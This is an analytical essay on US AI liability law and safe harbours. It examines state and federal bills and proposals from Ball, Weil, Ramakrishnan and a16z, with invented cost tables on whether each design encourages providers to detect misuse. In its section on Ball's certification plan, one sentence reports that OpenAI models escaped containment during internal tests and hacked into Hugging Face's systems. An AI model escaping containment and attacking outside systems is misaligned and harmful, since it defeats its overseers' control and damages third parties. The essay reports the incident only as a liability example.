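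In May, OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the bill's safe harbour. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* quotes the company's testimony that it had been "silent on the provision" and that some people had mistaken this for an endorsement. This explanation is not very convincing, since immunity was the bill's central provision and its sponsor, Senator Bill Cunningham, had called the bill "an initiative of OpenAI". Cunningham had written in April that the final version was highly unlikely to include sweeping liability relief. The bill went back to the Senate's Assignments committee on 22 May, when its last deadline expired, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

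Anthropic had backed a different bill, SB 3261. It would have required developers to publish safety and child-protection plans, and made them liable if their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. The proposal became SB 315, which OpenAI also endorsed. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in early July 2026.

SB 315 relies on fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, 2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and it gives private parties no right to sue (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). The law takes effect in January 2027. A year later, developers must also start hiring an independent auditor every year, which neither California nor New York requires (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework, so a developer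 could pass if it promised little monitoring, but should fail if it promised a lot and then stopped.

The federal RISE Act would cover mistakes by AI products more than deliberate misuse. The bill, U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), would protect a developer from lawsuits when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses its product to serve a client and the product makes an error. In return, the developer would have to publish a model card, which describes the training data, test results and limitations. It would also have to publish the model specification, which contains the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, including any that users can't normally see, and give professionals clear documentation of the product's known failures. A developer that acted recklessly or committed wilful misconduct would lose the protection.

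The bill also requires updates, which can again discourage developers from looking for faults. A developer has 30 days to revise its documents after it "discovers a new and material failure mode". If it misses the deadline and the missing update causes later harm, it loses its immunity for that harm. Suppose an AI medical assistant sometimes confuses two drugs with similar names. A developer that keeps testing its product discovers this on 1 March and must warn doctors by 31 March. A competitor whose product has the same fault never tests it after release, so it discovers nothing and its 30 days never begin.

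One condition could offset this. The model card must describe how the developer detects errors, at least as rigorously as its peers' cards do. If most developers test after release, a developer that doesn't would have to disclose an obvious omission, but if it did so accurately, it could still qualify.

The bill's stated rationale is that unclear liability slows the adoption of useful tools, and that professionals are responsible for understanding the tools they use. This division of responsibility suits a lawyer, who can look up every case that a chatbot cites, better than a radiologist whose model has found a pattern in a scan that no person can see. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the bill on 12 June 2025, and the Senate referred it to a committee. It will lapse if Congress has not passed it by January 2027, when the current term ends.

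### Certification by a private body

Ball, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, proposes that a government commission should license private organisations to set safety standards. Developers that chose to join would undergo an annual audit and, if certified, could not be sued under tort law for harm users caused by misusing their models. A developer would lose this protection if it broke the certifier's rules or acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence.

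The immunity in Ball's plan excludes harm from the developer's own use of a model. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped containment during internal tests and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*. Under Ball's plan, a developer could be sued over such an incident. SB 3444 could protect the developer if the damage reached $1 billion.

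Ball lists monitoring for illicit requests among the safeguards that AI governance should encourage. But the plan lets certifiers set the standards, so a company would have to monitor its users only if its certifier required it. Ball wants several certifiers to compete, partly so that they can try different methods, but the risk is that developers will choose the most lenient one.

Under the plan, if the commission finds that a certifier has ignored violations, it can revoke the certifier's licence, and every developer the certifier approved loses its protection. This would give developers a reason to avoid careless certifiers. But if the three largest developers all used the same certifier and it overlooked serious failures at one of them, the commission might hesitate to revoke its licence, because the two developers that had done nothing wrong would also lose their protection. Ball accepts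 that the power is a blunt instrument.

The case for immunity rests largely on comparing AI with telephone and electricity networks. A person defrauded over the phone can't sue the phone company, and Ball expects AI to become just as basic to the economy. If developers had to pay for every misuse of a technology with so many uses, they would pay for much of what goes wrong in society.

The comparison is weak for detection. An electricity supplier can't tell a fraudster's laptop from anyone else's, and phone companies generally aren't allowed to listen to calls. A chatbot provider's computers, however, process the fraudster's request, and its model already refuses some requests. The comparison works better for open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves, because their developers usually can't see what users do.

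Ball also criticises lawsuits as a way of setting safety standards. Juries with no technical expertise award very different sums for similar injuries, and plaintiffs tend to sue whoever has the most money. For example, the Chinese start-up behind an AI agent called Manus used models from Anthropic and Alibaba. If the agent had harmed someone in the United States, Anthropic would have been the easiest company to sue, however small its part in the harm. Victims receive roughly half of the money awarded in tort cases, compared with an estimated 85% under the US programme that compensates people injured by vaccines. These are good reasons to look for something better than lawsuits, but immunity alone would not give victims the compensation that the vaccine programme provides when it takes away their right to sue.

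The plan also has weaker versions, which may give developers more reason to detect misuse. A legislature could limit the immunity to smaller harms, such as property damage below $500 million, which is the reverse of SB 3444's approach. It could also replace immunity with a presumption that a certified developer took reasonable care, which a victim could rebut by proving, for example, that the developer had switched off its fraud classifiers after the audit. The developer's conduct between audits would still matter in court, but Ball expects some companies would not join on these terms.

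California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, was an early attempt to write this approach into law. It proposed giving developers a defence against claims for injury or property damage if a state-approved private body had certified their models. Connecticut has been more cautious. Transformer reports that its legislature passed a bill in 2026 for a voluntary pilot in which "independent verification organizations" would assess AI systems.

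### Finding and fixing violations

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, gives companies the clearest legal reward for testing. A company is not liable if it discovers its own violation through testing, including attempts to break its own system, or through feedback from others. The protection also covers violations found through an internal review if the company substantially follows a recognised risk framework, such as NIST's framework for AI. The Act also requires the attorney general to give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing.

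The defence for discovered violations gives providers less reason to look for misuse than it appears to. The Act mostly prohibits intentional conduct, such as deploying a system with the aim of encouraging crime or self-harm, and a company rarely needs to test its product to know its own intent. The Act also protects a company when another person uses its system in a prohibited way, whether or not the company looked for the misuse, so a provider whose customers commit fraud doesn't need the defence. The defence also doesn't stop a victim from suing under ordinary tort law.

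Colorado's first AI law, passed in 2024, contained a stricter defence. The law covered discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions, such as who gets a job or a loan. To use the defence, a company had to find a violation through testing, feedback or internal review, fix it, and follow NIST's framework or an equivalent. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that companies using these systems could also rely on that framework to show that they had taken reasonable care.

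Colorado replaced the law before its start date of 30 June 2026, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, so nobody ever used the defence. The new law starts in January 2027, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. It drops both the affirmative defences and the duty of reasonable care, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, so companies need a defence less than they would have under the old law.

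The new law instead gives companies 60 days to cure a violation if a cure is possible (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Cure periods normally start when the regulator notifies the company. A lender that waits for the attorney general to find a problem can then correct it and avoid a penalty, just like a lender that found the problem itself a year earlier. The old defence at least required the company to have discovered the violation through its own checks or someone's feedback.

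Utah's law on mental-health chatbots comes closest to requiring detection. Since May 2025, it has given suppliers of these chatbots a defence against claims under the state's professional licensing rules, such as a claim that the chatbot practised therapy without a licence. To use the defence, a supplier must have written a safety policy, filed it with the state and been following it at the time of the alleged violation. The policy must describe how the supplier tests the chatbot before release and regularly afterwards, how users can report harmful conversations, and how the supplier responds when someone is in immediate danger.

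Unlike SB 3444, the Utah law gives companies a reason to keep monitoring, because a company that stops is no longer following its policy and loses the defence. However, the defence covers a small group of products and concerns licensing, so it would not by itself defeat a wrongful-death claim like the one in *Garcia*. A company could also meet many of the defence's conditions by looking for users at risk of suicide, without looking for users who plan to hurt someone else.

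Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided that auditors follow established best practices. They also want to avoid a "liability gap". For example, if an auditor wrongly approved a provider's safeguards, a victim might be unable to sue either the auditor, who had immunity, or the provider, which had relied on the audit.

They would also make each audit finding expire when one of its stated assumptions stopped being true. A new release or a serious incident could trigger another review. For example, if an auditor approved a phishing classifier in March and the provider replaced the model in May, the approval might lapse. This suits AI better than an annual certificate does, since providers update their models far more often than once a year.

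Auditors can't yet check very much. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, and at the lower ones auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, which is not yet feasible. Immunity based on a lower-level audit would therefore reward some companies for detection that nobody had verified. Ball and Weil, who disagree about whether developers should be immune from lawsuits, both contributed to the paper, though its many contributors did not have to endorse every claim.

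### Proposals to increase liability

Several recent proposals would make AI companies easier to sue or prosecute. The main argument for them is that liability gives companies a financial reason to find risks and build protections before anyone gets hurt (Axios, *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026).

On 7 October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue the developers of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. If the final bill let third parties such as phishing victims recover purely financial losses, providers would have a reason to catch fraudsters, which they mostly lack now. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the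 senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic AI risks the same day.

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would add criminal penalties. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reports that it would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking. Senators who favour such liability argue that it would give companies more incentive to combat attacks by rogue agents and other harms, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Such liability might also lead companies to withdraw useful services, as Craigslist did when Congress passed FOSTA.

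Under other proposals, victims would not have to prove carelessness. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, the AI LEAD Act would apply product liability law to AI systems, including claims for defective design and failure to warn. Both attorneys general and private parties could sue. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has drafted a model bill that would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove a defect either.

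The institute's bill would also make a developer that releases open weights strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release, including those involving modified versions of its model. The developer usually can't monitor those versions, so looking for misuse after release would do little to reduce its risk. It could reduce that risk by testing more thoroughly before release or by not releasing the weights.

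A bill under negotiation in the Senate would create a duty of care, requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, had not published a text by 14 September, and who would run the safety tests was still in dispute.

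A design duty could improve models without improving detection. A developer might meet it by training a model to refuse more requests about pathogens, without checking whether users had found a way round the refusals. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes an earlier draft, the Trump America AI Act, with a broader duty to prevent foreseeable harm. Every large provider can foresee that some customers will attempt fraud, so under that duty a provider could hardly defend itself by claiming that it never looked for fraud.

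Researchers at LawAI, where Bullock works, address detection more directly by recommending that Congress create duties to monitor for harm after release, report it and respond to it. These duties would avoid the main weakness of SB 3444 and the RISE Act, but Congress or a regulator would still have to decide how much monitoring is enough.

Opponents of wider liability want Congress to limit it instead. The Fulcrum describes a federal framework that would not hold developers responsible when third parties misuse their tools, and would avoid open-ended rules that could generate excessive lawsuits. As described, this is closer to the broad immunity in Section 230 than to Ball's plan, in which developers have to earn their protection.

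Federal law could also replace state laws. In June 2026, Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft bill that would require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the bill would override state laws on AI development for three years, but not state laws on how people use AI. The bill would also extend the 2015 cybersecurity information-sharing law until 2035, giving companies long-term protection that the recent short extensions did not provide.

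Trahan's office argued that the federal government could apply standards on transparency and auditing better than individual states. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the override a "generational mistake" because it would stop states from responding to new harms. The Senate draft would also override state AI laws. Illinois's compulsory audits don't begin until January 2028, so Congress could cancel them before the first one happens.

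## Which designs would encourage AI developers to detect misuse?

A safe harbour encourages detection only if missing an attack costs the provider more than finding it. Suppose a man uses a chatbot to write malware that wrecks $100,000 of factory machinery. Finding such an attacker and acting on the discovery costs the provider $3,000 and brings in $1,000 of extra business. Of every ten attackers it finds, the provider stops eight. It bans the ninth promptly, but the damage has already been done, and a reviewer mistakes the tenth for a legitimate security tester. Detection therefore prevents 80% of the damage. These figures are invented, as are those in later examples unless a source is named.

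The table uses the earlier formula to calculate the private return on detecting this attack. That return depends on how often the factory's owner can prove which provider's chatbot the attacker used.

| Design | Owner traces every attack | Owner traces 5% of missed attacks and 50% of found ones | Owner traces 5% either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket immunity | −$2,000 | −$2,000 | −$2,000 |
| Immunity for publishing documents | −$2,000 | −$2,000 | −$2,000 |
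| Protection lost on knowledge | −$12,000 | −$7,000 | −$2,500 |
| Protection for detecting and acting | +$88,000 | −$2,000 | +$2,500 |
| No safe harbour, strict liability | +$78,000 | −$7,000 | +$2,000 |
| No safe harbour, negligence | +$38,000 | −$4,500 | $0 |

Under "protection for detecting and acting", the provider owes nothing if it acts promptly, even when the ban comes too late, but it is strictly liable for attacks it misses or wrongly dismisses. Under negligence, the court is assumed to find the provider careless in half of the missed attacks and in every wrongful dismissal. The published documents are assumed to promise no monitoring.

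If the owner can trace every attack, protection for detecting and acting gives developers the strongest incentive to search for misuse, followed by strict liability. If the search itself creates the evidence, strict liability ties for last with the knowledge-based rule, and searching isn't profitable under any design. Searching becomes profitable once owners trace more than 7% of missed attacks under protection for detecting and acting, 12% under strict liability and 14% under negligence.

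A safe harbour for providers that detect misuse and act on it also needs to be paired with strong liability. If a provider were liable for missed attacks only when it had been careless, the return with full tracing would drop from $88,000 to $38,000, the same as under a negligence rule with no safe harbour. A careful provider would already owe nothing, so the safe harbour would mainly give it more certainty.

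### Should a provider's own findings count against it?

If courts exclude the provider's search records (last column of the table), searching becomes profitable under two designs, but the owner of a wrecked factory can then prove only 5% of the cases in which a reviewer wrongly cleared the attacker. A narrower rule would exclude the records only when the provider had acted promptly. Under strict liability, this would raise the return on searching from −$7,000 to −$2,500, so searching would still lose money.

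A legislature could instead impose extra damages on a developer that harms someone and did not take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident, as Ramakrishnan suggests. If a provider that never looked for misuse owed triple damages, the return on detection under strict liability would rise from −$7,000 to +$3,000, and victims could still use the records.

van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, list three other remedies for the fear of creating evidence. Legislatures could require companies to investigate and document risks, treat that work as evidence of care, or replace negligence with strict liability for some risks. Ramakrishnan has since argued that strict liability would be a partial cure at most. Evidence that a company knew about a danger would still expose it to punitive damages, and evidence that its product caused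 the harm would become more damaging, because the victim would have little else to prove. The example supports him only when the search creates the evidence. In the other two columns, strict liability rewards detection more than negligence does.

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) offers a more optimistic view of record-keeping. It uses case studies from nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that transparency reduces the liability of responsible developers. The lawyers who told data-breach investigators not to write reports evidently expected written records to increase liability. Both views can be right, because good records help a company that handled a case well and hurt one that handled it badly. A company has to decide whether to keep records before it knows which effect they will have.

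Some protection could apply only to reports. *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*, by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), proposes that a developer receive liability protection for promptly reporting its model's failures to a federal agency. The agency could then warn other providers about a new type of attack. But if the protection covered the underlying facts as well as the report, a company could keep its most damaging evidence from victims by reporting it.

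### How much detection is enough?

The law doesn't need to set a minimum level of detection if victims can trace most attacks to the provider, because the provider then pays damages for the attacks it misses. Otherwise, a provider could catch a few obvious attackers, claim protection for those cases and ignore the rest.

A minimum standard could specify what a provider must have, such as approved classifiers and a certain number of reviewers, or what it must achieve. An auditor could test results by secretly planting 200 attack conversations and counting how many the provider flags. If the provider flags 160, its estimated detection rate is 80%, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. But this test measures only how well the provider catches attacks the auditor thought of. A provider that learned what the test conversations looked like could train its classifier to recognise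 them, pass the audit and still miss most real attacks.

Auditors could avoid this problem by reading a random sample of real conversations, but the sample would have to be very large. The earlier classifier for violence caught 90 of the 100 dangerous conversations in every million. It missed the other ten, so an auditor would have to read about 100,000 unflagged conversations on average to find one. Conversations that scored just below the threshold are a better place to look, but reading them doesn't help with attacks that the classifier fails to recognise at all. To find those, auditors also need to work backwards from incidents that victims and the police report.

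### Who audits the provider?

*Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), by the NTIA, a policy agency in the US Department of Commerce, discusses whether auditors should be liable to the public for faulty audits. The Future Society, an organisation the agency consulted, warned of "liability-washing", in which companies commission audits to escape liability. It opposed making auditors bear all the liability, because they may not be able to detect new kinds of risk, and preferred to share it between developers, auditors and the companies that deploy AI systems.

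Making auditors share liability would give them a reason to investigate more thoroughly, but it could also make audits scarce, because a small firm may be unwilling to risk a $100 million claim for a $200,000 fee.

Auditors may also lack independence from the companies they audit. Ramakrishnan observes that former employees of the leading AI companies founded and largely staff many of the organisations that test AI models. He thinks many of these former employees probably still hold shares in those companies. The organisations also depend on the companies' voluntary cooperation for access. A regulator could choose the auditor, charge the company for the work and guarantee access to the logs. This would remove the auditor's reason to please its client, but it would not increase the number of people with the necessary expertise.

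### What must a provider do after finding misuse?

A safe harbour for providers that detect misuse and act on it has to define "acting". If it covered every good-faith decision, including the reviewer's mistake about the security tester, the return in the middle column would rise from −$2,000 to +$3,000. But a provider could then hire very few reviewers and let them dismiss most flags after a glance. To prevent this, the law could protect mistaken dismissals only when the reviewer had read the relevant conversations and recorded a reason within a few days.

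Strong incentives to detect misuse also encourage providers to ban innocent people. With full tracing, each attacker caught under this design saves the provider $90,000 in expected damages. If each wrongful ban costs the provider $200 in lost fees, it can afford up to 450 wrongful bans to catch one attacker, before counting its other costs. Many of the people banned would probably be security researchers, whose questions about malware look much like an attacker's. If the provider also had to pay $1,800 in compensation for each wrongful ban, it could afford only 45.

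Compensation works only if wrongly banned people complain. In the Dutch maze experiment, participants contested many more removals when they could win compensation, but the total number of initial mistakes did not clearly fall. This suggests that a safe harbour should require a free appeal to a person as well as compensation, although applying the result to AI providers means extrapolating from students who played the part of hosts.

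A safe harbour that required a police report for every detected attacker would encourage doubtful reports. A safe harbour could instead require a provider to stop helping the user and preserve the evidence. It could limit the duty to report to serious threats against identifiable people, as California does for therapists.

Protecting privacy conflicts with the other requirements because software has to examine every conversation to find the few dangerous ones. A law could allow employees to read only flagged conversations and require the provider to delete the rest after 30 days. But the factory's owner might not discover the malware until the second month, after the logs that could identify the attacker had been deleted. Auditors would also have less material to check. Storing logs for longer would help both, but it would expose other users' conversations to leaks and to court orders like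 the one that covered 20 million ChatGPT logs.

### Should protection exclude serious harm or recklessness?

A safe harbour that excludes serious harm, as the EPA's audit policy does, would remove protection where looking for misuse matters most. One that covers only very serious harm, as Illinois SB 3444 would have, would weaken providers' incentive to prevent the worst attacks. Excluding reckless conduct seems better, because protection would then depend more on the provider's behaviour than on the size of the damage. A legislature could define switching off basic monitoring, or never building it, as reckless, so that providers couldn't escape the exclusion by remaining ignorant of misuse.

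None of these exclusions gives a company a reason to prevent harm too large for it to pay for. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets that can choose between three safety programmes for a model that could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The last two columns of the table, calculated from his figures, add the cost of each programme to the expected loss.

| Programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Total for the developer under strict liability | Total for society |
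|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic programme because it can lose at most $5 billion. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule gives it a reason to do more, since a careful developer owes nothing. The advanced programme costs the developer $50 million in total if a court accepts it as careful enough, $10 million less than the basic one.

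But this advantage has a limit that his discussion of the example doesn't mention. If the court requires the comprehensive programme, the developer would have to spend $200 million to avoid liability, so it is better off choosing the basic programme and risking bankruptcy. A negligence rule can therefore improve precautions against a catastrophe, but in this example it can't give the developer a financial reason to choose the best programme. This is one reason he wants regulation as well as liability.

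### How should the standard change?

A fixed safe harbour removes the reward for doing more than the standard requires. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that it could also freeze safety practices while they are still immature.

Ramakrishnan suggests a standard that would rise as developers adopt better precautions. A developer that wrongfully caused a catastrophe would face penalties or extra damages if it had not used a precaution that a comparable developer was already using and that plausibly would have prevented the harm. Its directors could also be personally liable. If one company started using a new method for detecting malware, all its competitors would then be under pressure to match it. However, companies might informally agree not to be the first to adopt an expensive safeguard, or might keep their best methods secret. A regulator could reduce this risk by collecting the methods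 confidentially and adding the successful ones to the standard.

Regular updates to the standard also create uncertainty, because a provider that passed an audit in January may not know whether it is still protected after a change in March. A short transition period would help, except for updates that address weaknesses attackers are already exploiting.

### Can small companies afford it?

A monitoring team that costs $2 million a year adds two cents per customer for a provider with 100 million customers and $2 for one with a million. a16z, which invests in start-ups, argues that audits, impact assessments and frequent lawsuits would therefore leave the market to the richest companies. It offers no measurement of this effect, but it is hard to dispute that fixed costs are a heavier burden for smaller providers.

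Exempting small providers entirely would give attackers an obvious reason to use them. A start-up that builds its product on a larger company's model could instead rely partly on that company's monitoring. The larger company sees the requests but may not know who the start-up's customers are, so the start-up would still have to identify and ban attackers.

a16z also suggests capping damages. A cap would not necessarily destroy the incentive to detect misuse. If the provider in the factory example owed at most $20,000 for each attack, the return under strict liability with full tracing would fall from $78,000 to $14,000, which is still a good reason to search. The cost would fall on the owner, who would recover at most a fifth of the damage.

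### What if the developer cannot see the misuse?

A safe harbour for detecting misuse after release offers almost nothing to developers of open-weight models, because they usually can't see what users do. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues contrast two early image generators in *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025). OpenAI ran DALL-E 2 on its own systems, filtered requests and suspended suspicious users. Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.0 with a licence and a filter for sexual images, but it couldn't enforce the licence and users could easily switch off the filter.

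People used versions of Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of real people without their consent, while the researchers know of no successful large-scale use of DALL-E 2 for this purpose. The two models differed in training data as well as in control over access. Stable Diffusion's training data contained a substantial amount of sexual material, whereas OpenAI had filtered such images out of DALL-E 2's.

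The researchers also studied ten families of downloadable video models. The Wan 2.x family accounted for 40% of search results for these models on three Reddit forums for sexual content, compared with 16% on three general forums. On Civitai, a website that distributes models, it accounted for 94% of the sexual videos found, but also 91% of the non-sexual ones, so its share there mostly reflects its general popularity. The figures do not separate videos of real people from other sexual content.

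If most misuse involves a few models, safeguards applied before release could matter a great deal. A developer can remove sexual images from the training data, test how easily others can undo its safeguards, and delay releasing the weights. Websites that distribute models can then look for versions designed for abuse and remove them. A safe harbour for open-weight models would therefore have to reward these precautions rather than the monitoring of individual users.

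Liability could also encourage developers to release their models' weights. Ramakrishnan points out that victims find it harder to prove which model an attacker used when no provider has logged the requests. Suppose victims could trace 30% of attacks made with a model that a provider runs itself, but only 5% of those made with a downloaded copy. Under strict liability, releasing the weights would cut the developer's expected damages from $30,000 to $5,000 for each attack that causes $100,000 of harm. Under negligence, a court could treat the release itself as careless, but only if the victim first traced the attack to the model.

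### Weil's case for strict liability

Weil argues that courts ask too narrow a question in negligence cases. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the journey was worth the risk. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he expects that a developer that did all the standard tests would probably escape liability if someone then got round its safeguards to run a huge online scam, even if its engineers had known the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

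Weil (2025) argues in *The Case for AI Liability* that strict liability would make a company consider losses to strangers as well as to its customers, and take any precaution worth its cost, including ones no regulator had thought of.

The strongest objection is that useful services also benefit strangers, and the developer isn't paid for those benefits. Ramakrishnan imagines a chatbot that teaches a beginner enough programming to rob a cryptocurrency wallet. A strictly liable developer would pay for the robbery but receive nothing for most of the good its other students did, so it might teach everyone less. Weil has suggested subsidies for beneficial AI, but Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't change how the developer treats a particular risky request, because refusing it would still avoid the liability.

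Monitoring weakens this objection when an attacker works inside the chatbot, because a provider that can detect the attack doesn't have to refuse everyone who asks about code. Monitoring can't help when the harm happens later and elsewhere, as when a student commits a robbery six months after the lessons.

Weil proposes addressing uninsurable catastrophes by awarding punitive damages for smaller incidents that could easily have been much worse. He estimates that if 1,000 such near misses occur for every catastrophe, the damages can account for harm up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, the multiple is ten. Such damages could discourage detection, because a provider that stopped most of an attack might hold the best evidence of how bad it could have been. Courts could reduce this problem by exempting companies that found and promptly disclosed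 the near miss from punitive damages.

Strict liability may also be narrower in practice than Weil's general argument suggests. Rhode Island's SB 358, which he helped design, would make a developer liable only if neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended the harm or could reasonably have foreseen it. The bill would help people harmed by an AI agent that commits fraud without being told to, but it would give the provider no additional reason to catch the factory attacker.

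### Ramakrishnan's adapted negligence rule

Ramakrishnan would keep negligence liability but widen the duty of care to cover serious wrongs by a model. He would also let a victim take a case to a jury by showing that the model had clearly malfunctioned, without further proof of carelessness.

These changes are better suited to a chatbot that encourages suicide than to one that follows a criminal's instructions. For deliberate misuse, Ramakrishnan leaves the extent of the duty open and accepts that courts may need to limit it. But he thinks developers should still be liable in some cases, such as when one provides information about suicide without using readily available monitoring that would have picked up strong signs of a user's distress.

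Weil's best reply is that a victim has to prove both that the developer was careless and that more care would have prevented the injury. The factory's owner might have to prove, from whatever records the provider happened to keep, that a reasonable search would have found the attacker. Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax the rules when proof is unusually difficult. For example, when a company fails to provide a warning, some courts presume that the victim would have followed it. Judges might also presume that a search the provider failed to run would have found the attacker, but the owner can't rely on that until they do.

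Weil also argues that negligence law can't cover a decision to release a model whose dangers nobody knows how to prevent. Ramakrishnan disagrees, citing a Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. This argument is convincing for an obviously dangerous model but less so for an ordinary chatbot with weak monitoring, because many people can use one safely.

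### Andreessen Horowitz's case for holding users responsible

a16z wants the law to presume that a user who prompts an AI system to produce something unlawful is the one liable for it. A victim could overcome this presumption if responsibility clearly lay with the developer, for instance because it had intentionally designed the product for wrongdoing. The firm argues that prosecuting fraud prevents it more directly than asking everyone who builds a general-purpose tool to predict how criminals might use it.

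The firm also warns that broad developer liability would lead companies to refuse whole categories of requests, restrict who can use their products and avoid releasing open-weight models. Craigslist's decision to close its personals section makes this fear plausible, but Craigslist was a host facing different penalties, so applying its example to AI developers is an inference.

a16z would not increase a developer's liability for anticipating misuse or notifying others of wrongdoing. Like a Good Samaritan clause, this would remove a penalty for looking without adding a reward. In the factory example, the return would be about −$2,000, as it is under blanket immunity.

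The presumption works badly when the attacker is anonymous, abroad or unable to pay, so Spier and Van Loo would hold platforms responsible in such cases. The factory's owner would probably recover nothing, even if the provider could have stopped the attack for $3,000. a16z's best response is that a liable provider might also refuse thousands of legitimate requests. This is a strong reason to limit liability for answering ordinary questions, but a weaker reason to excuse a provider that ignored clear signs of an attack.

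### The case for standards-based protection

Ball offers a compromise in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. A standards body, or the companies themselves, would set best practices, and any company that followed them would be protected from liability. A start-up with a better idea could ignore the standard, sell its product and rely on insurance. He also considers having companies accept a central regulator, like the US Food and Drug Administration, in exchange for immunity or firm limits on liability.

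With predictable rules, developers can invest in monitoring more easily, and judges without technical training don't have to invent a standard after an attack. Ball acknowledges that political pressure can distort a regulator's work and that courts may gradually weaken the limits of any protection.

The main objection is that a company can meet a best-practice standard and still release a dangerous system because, as Weil points out, researchers do not yet know how to make AI systems safe. The case for standards is stronger for misuse that companies already know how to detect, such as the sharing of known abuse images, than for new kinds of cyberattack.

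*Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) proposes different rules for different uses of AI and types of harm. The factory example partly supports this approach, because strict liability ranged from second-best to joint last depending on how easily the victim could trace the attack. But a chatbot can help with fraud, malware and violence in a single conversation, so its provider would need to know which rule applied to each part.

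### Predicted effects

The predictions below assume that the provider can see its users' requests. "Inference" marks conclusions drawn from the behaviour of hosts or from other industries.

| Design | Effect on detection | Effect on over-enforcement | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket immunity | Providers search where it pays commercially and neglect other harm | Little legal pressure to ban innocent users | Moderate for hosts, which searched for some harms and neglected others; weak for AI, by inference |
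| Immunity for publishing documents | Little effect beyond what the documents promise | Little, unless the documents require strict enforcement | Weak: mainly economic theory |
| Protection lost on knowledge | Discourages searching, but encourages action after a complaint | High when a complaint is doubtful | Moderate for hosts' over-removal and weak for deliberate avoidance; inference for AI |
| Protection for detecting and acting | Increases detection if missed attacks are expensive and the provider's findings don't create too much extra liability | High unless wrongful bans and reports also have a cost | Weak: theory, and inference from environmental self-audits that mostly disclosed minor violations |
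| Strict liability | Strong increase if victims can trace attacks; may discourage searching if they can't | High, including refused requests and withdrawn services | Weak: theory, and inference from Craigslist's response to a different kind of liability |
| Negligence | Increases detection if courts expect a reasonable search and victims can prove its absence | Moderate, depending on what courts demand | Weak: theory and a few early AI lawsuits |
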